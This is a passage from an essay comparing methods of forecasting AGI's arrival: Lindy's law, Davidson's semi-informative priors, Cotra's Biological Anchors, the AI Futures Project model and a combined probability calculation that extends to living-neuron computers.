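| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
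| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 531 years |

So a forecaster first has to decide how big a shift AGI needs. LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes disagree about that, and a forecaster can't work it out from Lindy's law.

Another approach is to assume that shifts come at regular intervals. In 2022 one forecaster argued that the next shift was due because about five years had passed between the rise of deep learning and the transformer, and another five since. He thought AGI was roughly one shift away, and said he would move his forecast well into the future if another year or two passed without one. Four years later, whether he was wrong depends on whether reasoning models count as a shift. A forecaster using Lindy's law in 2022 would have given a 5/9 chance, or 56%, of no shift by 2026, which now looks more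 sensible than expecting one at any moment.

Alexander also considers whether the easiest discoveries have already been made. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they age, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to help, so he regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound. The gaps on his own list shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. This fits his view that discoveries are speeding up, but people also remember recent advances better and are more likely to list them.

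Another of his arguments weakens his use of Lindy's law. He says the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, and that if it stopped working, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already have. If that is right, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of how long a search would take, because the richest laboratories weren't really searching for most of that time.

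A new paradigm also might not lead to AGI. Deep learning and the transformer were huge advances, but neither led to it immediately. If the next shift has a one in three chance of leading to AGI, a 25% chance of a shift within three years becomes about an 8% chance of one that does. The new paradigm would then need time to develop. ChatGPT, the first successful product based on the transformer, came five years after it. Alexander answers that companies spent most of those years building up computing power, which they now have. That is a good answer for a new algorithm that runs on graphics chips, but it doesn't apply to a method that needs different hardware.

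### The Berlin Wall and the old dog

The argument that today could be any moment in a period comes from the Princeton astrophysicist Richard Gott, who published it in *Nature* in 1993. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique by the physicist Carlton Caves, retells how Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between a third and three times its age again, or 2⅔ to 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

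For 95% confidence, the rule gives a range from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. For the transformer, that range is three months to 351 years.

Caves objects that Gott discards the ordinary work of collecting information about a thing and looking for the laws that govern it. In a follow-up, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves concludes that nothing justifies "indiscriminate use" of the rule. For example, Gott's rule gives a 12-year-old dog a 50% chance of living to 24, which is far too high given how long dogs live.

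The objection matters less when there is little other evidence. Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and nobody has data on how long AI paradigms last. But we do know roughly how much companies spend on AI and which rival methods exist, so Lindy's law is a poor forecast. It is still a good reply to the people Alexander is arguing with, because someone who says the next paradigm is unknowable can't also be confident that it is decades away.

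### Adding 299 imaginary failures

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, tried to improve slightly on such forecasts by using a little more information to estimate when AGI would arrive by any method. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains his model as a series of trials, like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Each trial without AGI lowers the estimated chance that the next one will succeed.

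In the simplest version, every year since 1956, when AI research got its name, is one trial. Davidson's central guess was that the first year had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI, based on how often ambitious research projects succeed. After n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n). There had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of 16 more, up to 2036, was

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

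That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. Most of the terms cancel, and the calculation reduces to Lindy's formula with an age of 363 years instead of 64. In effect, Davidson added 299 imaginary years of failure to the 64 real ones to reflect how hard AGI looked from the start. Without the imaginary years, the chance would have been 20%.

Davidson also counted trials by the number of researchers and by the computing power they used. Both have grown quickly, so most of the trials lie in recent years and the near future, which raises the estimate. His overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

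A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* thinks the method is useless because there was no clear "first trial" that could have had a probability. Another reader, in the discussion under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, argues for earlier dates. If the number of people interested in the question keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them will ask it during the last doubling, so a typical person who asks is already close to AGI's arrival. But people could have made the same argument during the boom in expert systems, which collapsed without producing AGI.

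A bigger problem is that the method ignores progress. Davidson's model counts 2025 as a failure to reach AGI, the same as 1965, even though AI could do very little in 1965 and earned a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The same formula gives only a 2.6% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026. The expert panel whose median date for AGI was 2050 gave a higher chance, as would almost everyone who follows the field.

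### Biological Anchors

A forecaster can include progress by measuring how fast AI is approaching some goal. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, did this in her *Biological Anchors* report of 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI and how fast AI companies were gaining computing power, then worked out when the two would meet. She also counted better algorithms as extra computing power, since a program that needs half as much computation is as good as a computer twice as large. In simplified form,

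years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth)

Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology. Some started from the brain's computation and assumed different lengths for the tasks the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The highest, around 10⁴⁵ operations, was an estimate of the computation done by all nervous systems over the history of evolution. Her median date for AGI was in the early 2050s.

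The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts that used the same approach with a simpler comparison. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and the future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each predicted it for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project calls this record surprisingly good, but Moravec's first date was wrong and the other forecasts are still open.

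In 2021 the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's method was worthless, whatever numbers she used. He thought the brain's computation showed only how much evolution's design needs, so it couldn't be used to estimate the needs of a method nobody had invented yet. He expected researchers to find such a method and make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could have built a working aeroplane in 1900, for instance, but many people could by 1920 because they had learned how. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have 30 years to find something better.

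### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks Cotra was right about almost everything except the date. As she predicted, progress came from giant data centres at a steady, measurable rate. But she and Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected the effective computing power behind the best AI to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

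Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.3 a year, when the true factor was about 3. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, but she expected progress towards AGI to be slower. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, new tasks than on old, easy ones.

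The simplified formula shows how much this matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁵, twelve factors of ten more:

| Yearly growth | Years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra and Davidson expected | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 8.3-fold, after correcting only the algorithms | 13.1 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, as measured | 11.7 | 2031 |

Cotra's real model let growth slow over time, so her own date was later than 2041. When the analyst John Crox put the measured values into Davidson's version, it gave 2030 instead of 2043.

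A mistake about how much computation AGI requires would have mattered less. If it took a hundred times as much as expected, the date would move by only two years at the measured growth rate. That partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody could know the right anchor, but not if the true requirement is a trillion times smaller, or if no amount of computation is enough with present methods.

According to Alexander, the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hadn't arrived by early 2026. He thinks the trends have changed only twice since deep learning began, around 2010 and in 2024, when models started to reason at length before answering. He considers the second change too small to count as a paradigm shift.

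One reader replied that it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Reasoning made up much of the difference, and Cotra's model didn't account for it. The reader also rejected Alexander's point that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Averaging corrects random errors in sensible estimates, the reader argued, but a method that bases an estimate partly on the nervous systems of prehistoric worms gives no reason to trust the estimates in the middle. Someone else in the discussion defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning gave the field about two years of nearly free progress but soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't keep replacing larger training runs.

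Alexander's two essays are hard to reconcile on the change of 2024. In February he considered it too small to be a new paradigm, but in May he counted it among six landmark discoveries that led to LLMs. If it was a shift of the size AGI needs, Cotra's model failed to predict one that came within four years, and the Lindy estimate should count from 2024. If it wasn't, Yudkowsky's new methods have yet to appear, and the estimate should count from 2017.

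Yudkowsky's forecast of the date looks more accurate than Cotra's so far. He said that AGI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed early or something else would replace it. Most forecasters now agree with him about the date, though mainly because of deep learning. Cotra gave a probability of under 10% to a date as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that her model was overconfident partly because it used single values for things like algorithmic progress instead of ranges.

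### How the AI Futures Project allows for missing abilities

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model that starts from METR's time horizon for software tasks and no longer from the brain. The model extrapolates that time horizon until AI can do all of a leading company's coding, then calculates how fast AI would automate the rest of AI research.

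The model assumes that present methods, with steady improvements, can get that far. Its makers adjust the results by hand to allow for the chance that these methods can't. Eli Lifland's version gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and moved the date by which he is 90% confident it will happen from 2062 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median but widened his forecast at both ends, with a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

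This is a reasonable way to treat a possible dead end. The date hardly changes if present methods fall slightly short, but it could move by decades if they fail completely, so the uncertainty belongs mostly in the tail of late dates. But Lifland's 23-year adjustment is a judgment, and his reasons for it don't distinguish a missing paradigm from a bug in the model.

Kokotajlo finds two of the proposed limits plausible: that LLMs can't keep learning on the job, and that they need too much data. He isn't sure that AI needs to overcome either one to automate AI research. Companies could frequently retrain a model on the experiences of all its copies and give it huge files of notes. He expects AI research to produce the missing paradigm soon after it speeds up, so LLMs wouldn't have to become AGI themselves.

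The group uses Lindy's law differently, as a warning about its own method. A trend that has lasted a few years is a fair guide to the next few, but the group's members say they wouldn't confidently extend this one for thirty years.

### Could an obscure method reach AGI in seven years?

The date of a paradigm shift depends on when someone discovers the new paradigm and how long it then takes to develop. In October 2025 Steven Byrnes, who expects a brain-like algorithm to overtake LLMs within 5 to 25 years, argued about the development time with a blogger who thought AGI before 2032 almost impossible. The blogger had written that even if somebody discovered the right paradigm soon, getting from conception to working AGI within seven years was "extremely unlikely".

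Byrnes answered with the history of LLMs. In 2018 they were the subject of a paper or two, and the best AI systems couldn't pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on them, researchers had written some 40,000 papers, and the models were solving new Olympiad problems. Anyone who predicted this in 2018 would have sounded absurd. A new method would also start with far more computing power, better software and more experts than LLMs did. Byrnes concluded that a forecaster with no other information should put the chance of seven years or less at around 50%, not below 10%.

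The blogger replied that LLMs are only one example, and that even they hadn't become AGI in seven years. Other examples take much longer:

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First papers on GPT-style models, 2018 | The LLMs of 2025 | 7 |
| LeCun's plan for human-level AI, 2022 | Human-level AI, by his own estimate in 2024 | At least 12 |
| Backpropagation, 1970 | AlexNet, 2012 | 42 |
| First model of a neuron, 1943 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | 73 |

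Another participant doubted that today's tools would help much, because engineers have tuned them for deep learning and a different method would have its own bottlenecks.

Much of the disagreement was about when to start counting. Byrnes agreed that a line of research takes far longer than seven years from its first obscure paper. He was counting from its last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore, so the right idea may already be ten years old and among hundreds of neglected projects. The table is less discouraging when counted from that later point, since neural networks needed only a decade to get from AlexNet to ChatGPT.

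The blogger had put the chance of AGI by 2032 at well below 0.1%. Byrnes objected to the extreme confidence of that estimate, and said he wouldn't have objected to a figure of under 20%. He was right, because no set of four examples can justify odds of 1 in 1,000. Part of the blogger's case is also out of date. The blogger pointed out that the best AI systems solved under 30% of ARC-AGI-2, but nine months later one solved 92.5%.

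But Byrnes's 50% isn't well supported either. He based it on the fastest large success in the history of AI, and most new methods, such as Hinton's capsules, achieved little in the seven years after their first papers. The figure only makes sense for a method that can reach AGI, and nobody can tell in advance which method that is.

### Putting the pieces together

These arguments fit into one calculation. AGI can arrive because present methods turn out to be enough, or because they aren't and somebody finds and scales up a successor:

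P(AGI by 2040) = p × c + (1 − p) × d × r

- p is the chance that present methods, with ordinary improvements, are enough.
- c is the chance that they get there by 2040, if they are enough.
- d is the chance that somebody finds a major new method early enough to scale it up by 2040.
- r is the chance that this new method is enough for AGI.

The following values are only an illustration. Let p be 50% and c 70%. For d, take Lindy's law with the clock starting in 2017 and allow five years for scaling. The discovery then has to come by 2035, nine years from now, and the chance of that is 50%. Let r be 50% as well. The result is

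0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.475

or about 48%. That is well above what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects by then, partly because its definition of AGI is so strict. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

| Input | Low and high value | AGI by 2040 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough (p) | 20% or 80% | 34% or 61% | 27 points |
| If so, they get there by 2040 (c) | 50% or 90% | 38% or 58% | 20 points |
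| The new method is enough (r) | 10% or 90% | 38% or 58% | 20 points |
| Start of the Lindy clock | 2010 or 2024 | 44% or 55% | 11 points |
| Time to scale up the new method | 10 years or 2 years | 43% or 49% | 7 points |

With these ranges, the overall chance depends most on whether LLMs are enough and least on the time to scale, which Byrnes and the blogger debated at length. The order changes for someone nearly sure that LLMs are a dead end. If p is 5%, the overall chance is 27%, with a range of 8% to 46% depending on whether the next big idea is the right one. That person should care much more about how many further discoveries AGI needs than about the latest LLM's test results.

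The formula also makes Alexander's argument precise. The value of p matters only to the extent that c differs from d × r, and here they differ by 45 points (70% against 25%). If we started the clock in 2024 and gave the next method a 90% chance of being enough, d × r would be 74%, and whether LLMs can become AGI would hardly affect the forecast. The need for a new paradigm should reassure people who fear AGI only if that paradigm is hard to find or will itself fall short.

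One forecaster who doesn't use Lindy's law gives AGI about a 20% chance within a decade if progress with LLMs fizzles out. He reasons that a training run with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, by one rough estimate, now costs only about $200,000, so many groups can afford to try new ideas at that scale. His figure is close to the illustration's, which with the inputs above is an 18% chance that a successor arrives within ten years. The agreement is partly luck, since a different r would have moved the 18% away from his estimate.

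The calculation allows for only one new method, although a second might succeed where the first failed. It also treats the search for a new method as independent of what happens to LLMs. If LLMs disappoint, investors may stop funding new ideas too, or, as Alexander expects, the laboratories may finally start looking for them. And if LLMs become good researchers before they stall, the successor could come much sooner than Lindy's law implies.

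### The same steps for living neurons

A biological successor depends on more steps. Suppose the question is whether a machine that computes with living neurons will be the first to reach AGI, and do so by 2040. Digital systems must not get there first, which has a 52% chance in the illustration. Somebody also has to find a reliable way to train neuron cultures by about 2035.

Lindy's law gives very different answers for that step. If we count from DishBrain's Pong games in 2022, the chance is 69%, because researchers have had little time to fail. If we count from 1983, when Michael Conrad made his forecast about biological computers, it is 17%. If we count from 2022 but add Davidson's 299 imaginary failures, it is 3%. Lindy's law always makes a young field look promising, which is a good reason not to apply it to one without other evidence of how hard the problem is.

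Take 17%. Engineers would then have five years to get from 200,000 neurons to a brain's 86 billion, which means doubling the number every three months or so, and they would have to keep the tissue alive and connected. A chance of 2% seems generous. Finally, the result has to be intelligent and not just large. Give that 25%:

0.52 × 0.17 × 0.02 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0004

That is about 1 in 2,300. Long chains of guesses like this tend to produce numbers that are too small, because people forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. For example, a company that could train neurons reliably would attract far more money for scaling up. With 69% for training, 10% for scaling and 50% for intelligence, the result is nearly 2%. If we instead keep the original estimate and change only the chance of solving training, to 3%, the result is about 1 in 13,000.

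The scaling step lowers the overall probability the most, and its difficulty depends on the deadline. A deadline in the 2060s would make scaling far easier, but it would also give digital systems, whether LLMs or their successors, much longer to reach the goal first.

Smaller claims need fewer steps. Fred Jordan's hope that biocomputers will be useful within ten years requires a training method that works and support equipment that uses little enough power. It doesn't require 86 billion neurons or the failure of digital AI. A forecaster could reasonably consider useful biocomputers within ten years hundreds of times more likely than living neurons reaching AGI first.
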